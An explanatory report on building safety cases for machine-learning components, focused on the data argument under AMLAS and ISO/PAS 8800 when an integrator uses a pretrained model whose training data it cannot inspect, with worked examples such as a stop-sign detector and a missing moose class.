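# Safety assurance of machine learning when the integrator cannot see the training data

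## Safety cases, pretrained models and what an integrator can see

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a product is safe enough to put into use. If the product contains a machine-learning model, some of that evidence has to concern data, because the model's behaviour comes from examples rather than a written specification. Developers following AMLAS (a method from the University of York) or ISO/PAS 8800 (an international specification for road vehicles) are expected to show that the examples suited the task. This is reasonable to ask of a company that collected the examples itself, but many companies now start from a *pretrained model*, which another organisation has trained on a large general dataset, and build it into a car, a medical device or a ship's voyage planner.

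The *integrator* builds someone else's model into its own product and must argue that the product is safe. The *supplier* trained the model and holds, or once held, its training data.

### Safety cases and Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers in many industries write safety cases. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. If the use or setting changes, the engineers have to make the argument again.

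Safety engineers often draw the argument in a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. The current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). A rectangle holds a *goal*, which is a claim. A parallelogram holds a *strategy*, the reasoning that connects a claim to the smaller claims beneath it. A circle holds a *solution*, which is a reference to a piece of evidence, such as a test report. Other shapes hold the context in which a claim applies and the assumptions behind it.

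Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, the journal paper on AMLAS, use a camera-based detector of stop signs as their running example. A much reduced version of their argument would look like this in words:

- Goal 1: The detector meets its safety requirements for stop signs on UK roads.
  - Context: a description of the roads, the weather and the car's camera.
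  - Assumption: the safety analysis of the whole car found the right requirements.
  - Strategy: argue over the detector's test results and over the data behind it.
    - Goal 2: The detector finds stop signs reliably, including in rain, fog and glare. Solution: the test results.
    - Goal 3: The data behind the detector, for building it and for checking it, were sufficient. Solution: the records of checks on the data.

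Goal 3 is the *data argument*. Under the rules of GSN, Goals 2 and 3 jointly support Goal 1, which means the author asserts that if both are true, Goal 1 is true. An author who cannot support Goal 3 therefore cannot quietly drop it and keep the conclusion. GSN offers two ways to record the problem. The author can place a hollow diamond under a goal to mark it as undeveloped, or use an assumption, which is by definition a statement deliberately left unsubstantiated. Either one shows a reviewer that support is missing, without supplying it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group adds that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth.

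### How a model gets its behaviour

In supervised learning, the developer has *n* pairs of an input and a correct answer, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ). For the stop-sign detector, each *x* is an image, which at high-definition size is a list of over six million numbers, and each *y* states where the signs are and what kind they are. Some unknown function *f* links images to right answers. Training searches for a function *h* that approximates *f*. It does so by adjusting the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, to make the average error on the examples small:

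$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and the loss *L* measures how far an answer is from the correct one. The developer wants *generalisation*, meaning good answers on inputs outside the training examples, but a small loss on these *n* examples does not guarantee it. If the examples contain no fog, the formula does not directly penalise wrong answers in fog.

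Pretraining is the same kind of minimisation on a far larger and more general dataset. For example, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text (a *token*) from the fragments before it. The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label it, and a supplier can use trillions of tokens. As a result, the supplier gathers data for breadth, without considering the hazards of any particular product.

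Fine-tuning then continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The final weights depend on both datasets, and no routine procedure separates what each contributed. Paterson and colleagues suggest that the developer of the sign detector in their example might begin with a network from an autonomous truck, because driving scenes are similar enough for the old weights to be a good starting point. This is plausible, but it is a judgment about the truck's data, and someone who did not know what those data contained would have difficulty defending it.

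### Development, internal test and verification data

A model can do well on its training examples by fitting their quirks, so developers hold some data back. Paterson and colleagues distinguish between three sets. The development team builds the model with the *development data*, then uses the *internal test data* to assess candidate models and decide whether one is fit for release. The *verification data*, which must be collected and managed independently of the development team, is used only after a model has been chosen. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) has a similar arrangement, in which a quality or certification team holds a "certification set" that developers never see. The applicant for certification should also check that no example from this set was used to develop the model. With a pretrained model, that check would have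 to cover the supplier's data.

The word "validation" often causes confusion here. In machine learning, validation data are part of the development data, and developers use them to compare candidate models and choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of each change to the weights. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines validation data this way and reserves "testing data" for the independent evaluation before release.

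Safety engineers use the terms "verification" and "validation" in a different sense. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical methods for AI safety, takes its definitions from the car industry's functional-safety standard. Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements. Validation determines whether those requirements were good enough to make the system safe, usually through extensive testing of the whole product in real operating conditions.

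ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), uses "validation" in both senses. The consultancy LHP describes the specification's "validation dataset" as the one for comparing and tuning candidate models, while the table of contents has a separate heading for "AI system safety validation". So a supplier who reports good validation results may mean only that the model did well on the data its developers used to tune it.

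From here on, *development data* means all data that developers train or tune on, including what they call validation data. *Verification data* means data withheld from the developers for judging the finished model. A *validation test* is a test of a finished model or product, never a step in tuning it.

### What the integrator can see

A product that contains a pretrained model has several makers. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, and a third adds safety filters and company knowledge. Each can typically see and control only the parts it manages.

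How much an integrator can see of a model varies a good deal, and access to the model is separate from information about it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for outside evaluators, but it also applies to integrators. The paper divides access into *black-box* (send inputs, read outputs), *grey-box* (see some internals, such as the probabilities behind an output) and *white-box* (see everything inside the model and fine-tune it). Knowledge of the training data counts as information, not access, so an integrator can have complete white-box access and still know nothing about the data.

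For the data argument, four combinations matter most.

| What the integrator gets | Current example | Test | Fine-tune | Inspect internals | Search the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface only | Claude Fable (Anthropic) | Yes | Only if the supplier offers it | Little or nothing | No |
| Downloadable weights, no data | Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
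| Weights and a description of the data | Granite Docling V2 (IBM) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only read the description |
| Weights and the full data | Olmicro 2.7B (Ai2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An integrator that uses a model through an interface pays by usage. The news tracker AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* page, for example, lists Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens. The integrator can test such a model as much as its budget and the supplier's usage limits allow, but the weights stay on the supplier's computers. If the supplier replaces or withdraws a version, test results for that version lose much of their value as evidence.

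Downloadable weights remove that problem, since the integrator can keep one file and test it for years. But they usually come without the training data, as with Qwen3.8-27B, a popular current model with 27 billion weights. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* notes that most models sold as "open source" release only their weights and keep the datasets private. The integrator can see which internal values respond to a stop sign and measure how they change in fog, but cannot recover a list of training images from the weights. Researchers have sometimes got models to reproduce passages from their training data, which proves that those passages were there. The method cannot prove that something was missing, which the integrator would need to know to support a claim about coverage.

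The third level is the hardest to assign a model to, because descriptions range from a sentence to a long technical report. IBM released Granite Docling V2, which converts document pages into structured text, at the end of November 2026. IBM's 2025 model card (a short document that accompanies a model) for the first Granite Docling described the training data as a mix of public and synthetic datasets and named several of them. An integrator would need to check that the V2 card gives as much detail. Even with a good card, the integrator has to trust the supplier's account of what the datasets contained and how the supplier filtered them.

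Developers rarely release a model's full training data. On 30 November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit, released Olmicro, a set of five language models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, all five are "fully open", and the release includes the training data and code. With a model like this, an integrator can look for its hazards in the training data and check whether the data already include its verification examples.

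The integrator cannot read all of the data, though. Ai2's larger Olmo 3 model, from November 2025, was trained on a dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens, which Ai2 (2025) released in full. At about three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 30,000 years to read it. The integrator has to inspect it by searching, sampling or using a tool like OlmoTrace, which traces a model's outputs back to its training data, according to a press release on Business Wire. These methods are better at finding things the integrator thought to look for than things it didn't expect.

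Olmicro 2.7B offers this much visibility, but it is a small research model. An integrator whose task needs one of the strongest models will generally have to accept the visibility described in the first or second row of the table.

### Upstream and downstream

McDermid and colleagues call the safety work on the two sides of this arrangement *upstream* and *downstream*. In upstream work, the supplier examines a general model apart from any particular use. It measures what the model can do, has experts try to make it misbehave, and adds safeguards against outcomes such as help with building weapons. Downstream work is the older engineering tradition of starting from a hazard in a particular setting and tracing its possible causes through the design. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory,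 the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

Upstream results are hard to use downstream. A downstream target may allow one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation, or fewer. McDermid and colleagues contrast this with upstream tests in which attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeed tens of percent of the time. They add that nobody can judge how bad such a figure is without knowing how the model will be used. They would like the two kinds of work to connect. For example, upstream researchers know that models can fail when their inputs differ from their training data. A downstream engineer could then ask whether road signs in France and Germany differ enough to send a car down an unsafe path. To answer that from the data, the engineer would have to know which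 countries' road signs the model was trained on.

The overall safety case that McDermid and colleagues sketch has the same difficulty. One module covers the general-purpose model, and its evidence comes mainly from capability tests and attacks by experts. Another covers the model for the specific purpose and is guided by AMLAS, so it includes a data argument. The pretraining data do not fit neatly into either module, because the supplier that has the data does not know the product's hazards, and the integrator that knows the hazards has usually never seen the data.

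They write that downstream safety "requires visibility of the design". Training data are a large part of a machine-learning model's design, so the question is what the downstream party can argue about data it did not choose and cannot inspect.

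## How AMLAS derives data from safety requirements

AMLAS is a procedure for writing the safety case of a machine-learning component while the team is still building the component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the full instructions, which Paterson and colleagues later applied to their road-sign detector. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists other published uses, including a satellite wildfire alarm, an emergency braking system and software that recommends treatment for sepsis.

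AMLAS has a separate stage for data because the data take the place of a written specification. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson write in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) that the data "encode the requirements we wish to be embodied in our ML model". The team therefore has to derive the data from the safety requirements, much as it would derive a specification.

### The six stages

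1. *Scoping.* The team takes the safety requirements for the whole system and decides which of them the component has to meet.
2. *Requirements.* It translates these into ML safety requirements, which are measurable demands on the model's performance and robustness.
3. *Data management.* It writes data requirements, gathers data to match them and checks the result.
4. *Model learning.* It trains candidate models, picks one and logs its decisions. In the road-sign example, this is where the team starts from the truck model's weights.
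5. *Verification.* Independent testers try the chosen model on data that its developers have not seen.
6. *Deployment.* The team puts the model into the product, tests the two together and plans how to monitor them in use.

At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the details of the product. This adds up to considerable paperwork. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete AMLAS safety case for a simulated emergency braking system, Borg and colleagues list 34 lettered items, from the system safety requirements [A] to the deployment argument [HH]. The team may also have to return to an earlier stage, for example to collect more data in foggy conditions if the model fails its tests in fog.

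### From a missed stop sign to a precision threshold

The hazard in the road-sign example is a car that misses a stop sign and enters a junction at speed. Analysts first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide that figure by the number of stop signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles to get a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames as the car approaches, so the analysts then work out how many of those frames the detector has to get right. The car's top speed and its worst-case braking determine how far away detection has to start.

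Paterson and colleagues arrive at three safety requirements for the detector:

- SR1: it detects a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability that it reports a stop sign where there is none is below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: it places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

They do not show how misses per 1,000 miles translate into 95% of frames, so the figures are best read as illustrations. The figures also depend heavily on the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, a 1% error rate allows a phantom stop sign every ten seconds on average, which would be intolerable unless the driving software waits for the same result in several frames. Misses may also bunch together, since fog that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. For the braking system, Borg and colleagues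 address this with a separate requirement that, in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the detector miss a pedestrian in at most one image.

Stage 2 turns SR1 to SR3 into something a developer can measure on a dataset. The detector draws a box around each sign it finds. Developers score the box by its *intersection over union*, which compares it with the box a human labeller drew:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}}$$

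A detection counts as correct if the label is right and the IoU is high enough. *Precision* is the share of reported signs that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real signs that the detector finds. A developer can usually raise one and lower the other by changing how confident the detector must be before it reports a sign. *Average precision* summarises precision over the whole range of recall, and *mean average precision* (mAP) averages that over the classes of sign. The first ML safety requirement, MLR1, is that the mAP for stop signs is at least 0.90.

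This is convenient because one number reflects missed signs, false alarms and position, but it can hide a failure to meet SR1. A detector that never raised a false alarm but missed the sign in 8% of frames would score about 0.92, so it would meet MLR1 but fail SR1. Paterson and colleagues say the team must show that the threshold satisfies all three safety requirements, and Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying too much on a single measure. A team using this threshold would still have to check SR1 directly.

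The second requirement, MLR2, is about robustness. The detector has to keep its mAP of 0.90 across a range of conditions, which the team draws up with experts on the operating environment:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | none, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Share of the sign obscured | none, 10%, 50% |
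| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

This list matters more for the data than anything else in the first two stages, because in Stage 3 the team uses it as a checklist for what the images should contain.

### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

Under AMLAS the data requirements have to cover four properties, which come from the 2019 survey by Ashmore and colleagues.

*Relevance* is how well the data match the setting in which the product will operate. For example, Hawkins and colleagues say that X-ray images for a diagnostic system in UK hospitals should come from the types of machine those hospitals use.

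*Completeness* is how fully the data cover the conditions the system will meet, including combinations of conditions. Other authors often call this coverage. A dataset can lack some combinations even if each condition appears often. For example, if all the cows in a set of animal photographs stand on grass, the model may learn to recognise grass instead of cows.

*Accuracy* is how faithfully the samples and their labels reflect reality. Faulty sensors, faulty software and careless labelling can all reduce it. Even conscientious experts can produce poor labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three specialists labelled retinal images twice, first by majority vote and then by discussing each label until they agreed. The same model's error rate was 30% lower with the second set of labels.

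*Balance* is how evenly the samples fall across classes, or across other features that matter. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. In its training data, 93.6% of the patients were male, although doctors would use the model for women too.

Balance and completeness are easy to confuse. Ashmore and colleagues describe balance as an internal view of the data and completeness as an external one. A team can check balance by counting the examples it has, but to check completeness it must compare them with the world. For example, a dataset with a thousand photographs of each road sign would be balanced but far from complete if every photograph was taken on a sunny day.

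Completeness is the hardest of the four. Ashmore and colleagues divide it by where an unusual input comes from. A fly on the camera lens belongs to the operating environment, a cracked lens is a system failure, and a sticker designed to fool the detector is an attack. A team can find the relevant failures by going through the system's design. There is no similar inventory for the operating environment, and Ashmore and colleagues list completeness in that area as an open challenge.

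### The data requirements for road signs

Paterson and colleagues write five data requirements for the detector and describe how a team might check each one.

| Data requirement | Property | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images are representative of those from the car's camera | Relevance | Used a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| DR2: all signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | Relevance | Took the images in Germany, then looked for signs that do not apply in the UK and removed them |
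| DR3: each box contains the whole sign, even if something obscures part of it | Accuracy | Trained the labellers and checked a random sample of their boxes |
| DR4: every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | Balance | Merged rare warning signs about wildlife into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs |
| DR5: samples exist for each viable combination of the listed conditions | Completeness | Matched each image to the conditions, found too little heavy rain and added synthetic images |

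The German photographs are a slightly odd choice, since Ashmore and colleagues had used a dataset of only German road signs as their example of irrelevant data for a UK system. Removing the signs that do not apply in the UK does not add the British signs that Germany lacks. Checking against DR4 should reveal those gaps, because it requires an equal number of samples of every sign in the Highway Code. Paterson and colleagues report a check for signs that were rare or too common, but they do not mention any that were absent.

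The fix for DR4 also has drawbacks. After the merger, the detector can no longer distinguish between different wildlife warnings. This probably does not matter for stopping at junctions, but someone should check it against the safety requirements. Discarding speed-limit images improves the balance but leaves fewer images to satisfy DR5.

Under AMLAS, a team may use an existing dataset instead of collecting its own if it records why the dataset suits the new use. Hawkins and colleagues discuss a public collection of pedestrian videos as an example. The videos are carefully labelled and show varied pedestrians, but they cover only a limited range of road crossings, which the team would have to justify. The team has to look at the videos to notice this limitation. The checks on DR1 to DR5 also depend on having the images, the records that came with them, or some contact with the people who took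 and labelled them.

### Why full coverage is out of reach

DR5 is the most demanding of the five. The number of combinations in the list of conditions is

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$$

for each type of sign. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, wrote a version of the same example for BSI, the British standards body, and gives the size of the dataset: about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign. That is about 1,200 images per class on average, and the team sets aside 20% of each class for internal testing.

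So even if every image of a stop sign showed a different combination, about 30% of the combinations would have no image. DR5 covers only *viable* combinations, but the team would have to rule out more than 500 of the 1,728 as impossible before each remaining combination could have one image.

In practice, some photographs will show the same combination as others. If 1,200 images fell at random on 1,728 equally likely combinations, they would cover only about half. Covering all of them by chance would take about 14,000 images per sign, or 600,000 for the 43 classes. Real weather is much less evenly distributed, and a photographer could wait years for heavy rain, thick fog, low sun and a badly damaged sign to coincide. Even one image of each combination would be little evidence of whether the detector works 95% of the time.

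Teams usually fill these gaps by making the missing images. In Hawkins's version, the team adds fog with simple mathematical models and adds glare and rain with generative AI, then inspects a random sample of the results. This improves completeness but may reduce relevance. Ashmore and colleagues consider it an open challenge to show that synthetic data reflect the real world and not the quirks of a simulator. The AI-generated images also depend on the generative model's own training data, a second dataset that the team may not be able to examine.

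Hawkins and colleagues expect a systematic search for gaps in the data, with a reason why each gap is acceptable. They do not expect full coverage, which they say is impossible for most practical systems. In a similar example they count 16,856 combinations of sign, time of day, weather and obstruction. A search might reveal, for instance, that the dataset contains no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. By this standard the check on DR5 in the road-sign example is weak, because it found a shortage in one condition, heavy rain, whereas the requirement concerns combinations.

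### The data argument, claim by claim

The team now has everything it needs to fill in the argument pattern for data. In the numbering of the 2021 guidance, it looks like this:

- G3.1: The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient.
  - Context: the development data [N], the internal test data [O] and the verification data [P].
  - Strategy: argue over the data requirements [L].
    - G3.2: The data requirements are sufficient to make it possible to develop a model that meets the ML safety requirements. Solution: the data requirements justification report [M].
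    - G3.3: The data satisfy the data requirements. Context: the data generation log [Q], which records how the team collected, processed and added to the data.
      - G3.4: They meet the relevance requirements. Solution: the relevance results in [S].
      - G3.5: They meet the completeness requirements. Solution: the completeness results in [S].
      - G3.6: They meet the accuracy requirements. Solution: the accuracy results in [S].
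      - G3.7: They meet the balance requirements. Solution: the balance results in [S].

Document [S] is the "ML data validation results". This is another sense of "validation", meaning a check of the data against the data requirements. The finished argument is document [T].

G3.2 is about whether the team asked for the right data, and G3.3 is about whether it got them. A team can support much of G3.3 by counting and sampling, but to support G3.2 it has to judge what a model will be able to learn. Hawkins and colleagues suggest expert review and statistical analysis.

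Borg and colleagues had expert reviewers from several automotive organisations read the data specification separately, each from an assigned perspective. The reviewers then met to compare findings, and afterwards checked that the problems had been fixed. The record of this inspection serves as report [M]. Borg and colleagues also drew up a matrix linking each requirement on the model to the data requirements that support it. A reviewer can use the matrix to spot a safety requirement with no supporting data, but not to establish that the data supporting the others are enough.

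Their evidence for G3.3 is unusually good because they generated all the data in a simulator and deliberately kept the operational design domain small. It covers a rural road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. Eight simulated people each appear in 616 scenarios that vary the person's speed, direction and position, giving 4,928 scenarios in total.

Even so, the model was never trained on images of a child. One of the completeness requirements calls for images of every type of pedestrian in the domain, and G3.3 is supposed to hold for each dataset. The three datasets together contain all eight people, but Borg and colleagues kept each person in a single dataset because the scenes are so alike that mixing them would have made the datasets too similar. As a result, the development data contain three adults, and the only child is in the verification data. Readers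 can discover this because Borg and colleagues published the data and listed who is in which part.

### Test results and confidence in them

In AMLAS, the claim that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements rests on the verification results from Stage 5. That claim cites the model and the data as context, and the data argument attaches to that context at an *assurance claim point*, drawn as a small black square in the AMLAS diagram. The data claim therefore has a different role from the test results, though a simplified diagram may show them side by side as equal supports for the claim that the detector is safe.

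The idea predates AMLAS. In 2011 Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, proposed splitting a safety case into two arguments. The *safety argument* contains only claims about the system and how its designers control its hazards. The *confidence argument* gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument, and is attached at marked points wherever the author draws an inference, cites context or relies on evidence. For example, if the evidence in the safety argument is a stress test showing that a part can withstand the forces on it, the confidence argument covers whether this was the right kind of test and whether the testers followed the procedure.

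They define an *assurance deficit* as any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. They also call it a blind spot, because the missing evidence could support the claim or count against it.

The road-sign detector might score an mAP of 0.93 on the verification images, and the data argument gives a reason to expect similar results on roads the testers never photographed. If the verification data contain no half-hidden 40 mph signs in morning rain, that gap is less worrying when the development data contain plenty of them. If neither dataset has any, the team has no direct evidence of how the detector handles them.

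A team with no data argument can therefore still present its test results, but it has weaker grounds for believing that they hold more widely. How much weaker depends on the tests. AMLAS requires a data argument, and Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues regard both arguments as essential to a compelling case. They accept that some deficits will remain, provided that the author identifies them and explains why they are too small to cause concern.

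In their notes on G3.2, Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone cannot guarantee that the model will meet its safety requirements, and that the data only have to make such a model possible. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with traffic signs. A model may fail on a rare sign because only a few training images show it, which is a gap in the data. It may also fail on a sign that the data do contain, because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score and the resulting model never learned that sign. A check of the data could find the first failure but would miss the second, so the safety claim has to rest on tests.

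### What AMLAS covers and leaves open

AMLAS is mainly for *off-line* supervised learning, in which training ends before the model goes into use. The 2021 guidance suggests that parts of AMLAS may also benefit other kinds of machine learning. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues focused on traditional components, such as neural networks that classify images, and not on generative models such as large language models. They left unsupervised learning to future work.

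This limits how far Stage 3 applies to pretraining data. The text that a language model learns from has no classes to balance and no labelled bounding boxes to check for accuracy.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the stage for systems that learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Because these systems generate their own data as they learn, the paper replaces the three datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. It keeps the four properties but reinterprets them. Accuracy now means that the simulator behaves like the real world, and completeness means that it covers the operating environment.

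A more basic difficulty, which also affects supervised learning, is how to justify the four data criteria from a safety perspective. Paterson and colleagues list this as an open question. It concerns G3.2, the claim that the data requirements are sufficient, and a team faces it even if it collected every image itself. Borg and colleagues tried to make their requirements more precise by removing the word "sufficient", which an earlier set of pedestrian-detection requirements had used, and calling for things like the "complete range" of environmental factors. A reviewer can check that more easily, but it does not explain why data with the complete range would produce a safe enough model. In the road-sign example, the team decides that it has too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones, but Paterson and colleagues do not say how many would have been enough.

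## What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of datasets

ISO/PAS 8800 requires a developer to do certain kinds of work on its datasets, document that work and argue that the result is safe enough for the particular project. It does not specify a number of images. According to its introduction, the uses of AI in vehicles are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements to make the risk low enough in every case.

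ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a *publicly available specification* (PAS). A PAS needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full International Standard, so ISO can publish it sooner. Within six years, ISO must convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it. ISO sells the 172-page document for 227 Swiss francs. Conformity is voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires it.

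### Faults and insufficiencies

ISO/PAS 8800 extends two older standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken chip or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, such as when a camera cannot see a pedestrian against a low sun. It calls this kind of weakness a *functional insufficiency*.

An AI component can have both faults and functional insufficiencies. According to Jama Software (2025), which sells requirements management tools, ISO/PAS 8800 defines AI safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from AI errors caused by either. Safety here means only freedom from physical injury and damage to health.

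A gap in the training data usually leads to a functional insufficiency, so a company that looks only for faults can overlook it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The software might mistake a similar road next to a motorway for the motorway itself and offer the feature there. Under ISO 26262, Abbaspour and colleagues rate the possible injuries as severe, the situation as uncommon and the driver as normally able to cope. Those ratings put the hazard in the lowest class, "quality management", which carries no special safety requirements. Under ISO 21448, the same ratings call for an assessment of the remaining risk, and one possible cause of the software's error is a flaw in what the model learned. Abbaspour and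 colleagues therefore argue that ISO/PAS 8800 should apply to such a component despite its low rating.

Safety engineers were already supposed to look at training data before ISO/PAS 8800 was published in 2024. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), a paper from the self-driving truck developer Torc, notes that an annex to ISO 21448 describes the need to analyse the off-line training process. ISO/PAS 8800 develops this into a full set of requirements.

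### From a missing animal to a collision

ISO/PAS 8800 includes a causal model of how functional insufficiencies arise. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, from the testing and certification company, illustrates it with a dataset that lacks a class of animal. If the animal is a moose, the chain might run as follows:

1. The dataset contains no examples labelled as moose. This is the *dataset insufficiency*.
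2. The trained model cannot reliably recognise a moose. This is the functional insufficiency.
3. A moose walks onto the road in front of the car. This is the *triggering condition*, the circumstance that exposes the weakness.
4. The model reports a clear road, which is an AI error.
5. The car does not brake, which is the hazard.

Nothing in the car malfunctions at any point. The weakness can also go unnoticed for years, because steps 1 and 2 have no visible effect until a car encounters a moose, and tests will reveal it only if they include a moose.

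Not every gap in a dataset leads to a hazard. A model that mistakes a moose for a cow may still cause the car to brake, and a car that operates only in central London is unlikely to meet a moose. To judge whether a gap matters, an analyst therefore needs to know about the roads and the rest of the car as well as the data.

### The obligations on datasets

The clause on data runs to about 15 pages. Hawkins lists its requirements, which use the word "shall" to mark what a developer has to do to claim conformity. The developer has to:

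- define a lifecycle for the datasets used to develop the AI system, from gathering and creating them to checking and maintaining them;
- allow for repeated changes to the datasets, for example when cars on the road reveal a weakness;
- identify the *data-related safety properties*, which are the qualities the data need for the system to be safe, and use them throughout the lifecycle;
- analyse the datasets for insufficiencies, find the root causes and work out whether they could lead to a violation of an AI safety requirement;
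- write dataset requirements that address these insufficiencies, with countermeasures to prevent them, mitigate them or both;
- keep each dataset requirement traceable to the AI safety requirements.

"AI safety requirements" are roughly what AMLAS calls ML safety requirements. Hawkins's list contains no exception for data that another company collected. However, ISO/PAS 8800 excludes the development of AI elements that are not part of the vehicle. It therefore covers a model stored in the car. For a model that runs on a supplier's servers, it covers the model's interactions with the car but not its development.

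*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the lifecycle in more detail. The developer writes the dataset requirements, designs the dataset (for example, how much of it to simulate), and then collects and labels the data. *Dataset verification* checks the finished dataset against its requirements, and *dataset validation* checks that it suits its intended use. AMLAS uses the term "data validation" for something closer to dataset verification. Maintenance continues after the product is on the road.

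One of the sample requirements from Abbaspour and colleagues calls for at least 10,000 images, all of them labelled. A dataset of 11,000 images with 1,500 unlabelled would fail. This requirement is easy to verify, but it gives no reason why 10,000 images are enough. Abbaspour and colleagues say that reviewers should confirm that the number is statistically adequate for the operational design domain, but they do not show a calculation. Their example of validation is more informative. Vision systems are known to mistake shadows for obstacles, so the team creates difficult shadow scenes in a simulator and adds them to the test data.

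### Nine properties of the data

Abbaspour and colleagues take nine safety properties from ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Several overlap with the AMLAS properties. Hawkins uses only the four AMLAS properties in his worked example, and Abbaspour and colleagues say a developer may need to add others, so the nine seem to be a starting point.

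Independence means that information must not leak from one dataset to another. It has no direct counterpart among the four AMLAS properties, although AMLAS also keeps its verification data separate. A developer can violate independence by putting neighbouring frames of one video into both the development data and the verification data, or by filming both sets on the same streets in the same weather. This can make a model look much better than it is. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test portions often cover the same places. When the researchers split the data by location, the measured performance of models that draw road maps dropped significantly.

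The paper also assesses well-known datasets against the nine properties and finds that KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, three large collections of real driving data, only partly address completeness and representativeness. For example, nuScenes covers only Boston and Singapore, so a developer that used it for a car sold elsewhere would have to find out what was missing.

### Looking for insufficiencies and their causes

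Dataset safety analysis takes up about six pages of the clause, more than any other step in the lifecycle. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend four methods that safety engineers already use on machinery and software.

- In a *hazard and operability study*, experts apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to a description of the dataset. They might come up with "no moose" or "fewer animals at night".
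- In a *fault tree analysis*, they start from an accident, such as a collision with an animal, and work back to possible causes in the data.
- In a *failure mode and effects analysis*, they take each step of collecting and labelling the data and ask how it could go wrong.
- In a *system-theoretic process analysis*, they look for unsafe actions that could arise from interactions between parts of the system, even if no single part has failed.

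These methods depend heavily on who takes part. A fault tree needs a hazard that someone has already identified, and guide words only help experts who know what could be on the road. For example, a team from a country without moose might go through every guide word without considering a moose on the road.

The choice of countermeasure depends on the root cause. If the moose are missing because the camera cars drove only in cities, the developer could send the cars into forests, where they would probably also record deer and wild boar. If the images contain moose but the list of labels left them out, the problem is worse, because training will have taught the detector to treat moose as background. Relabelling the images would fix that, but more driving would not. If neither countermeasure is practical, the developer could mitigate the problem elsewhere in the car, for instance with a radar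 that detects large objects of any kind.

### What an assessor would expect to see

ISO/PAS 8800 calls the documents and other results of each phase *work products*. The first four in the table are the ones Hawkins lists for data. An assessor would need the others to understand these four.

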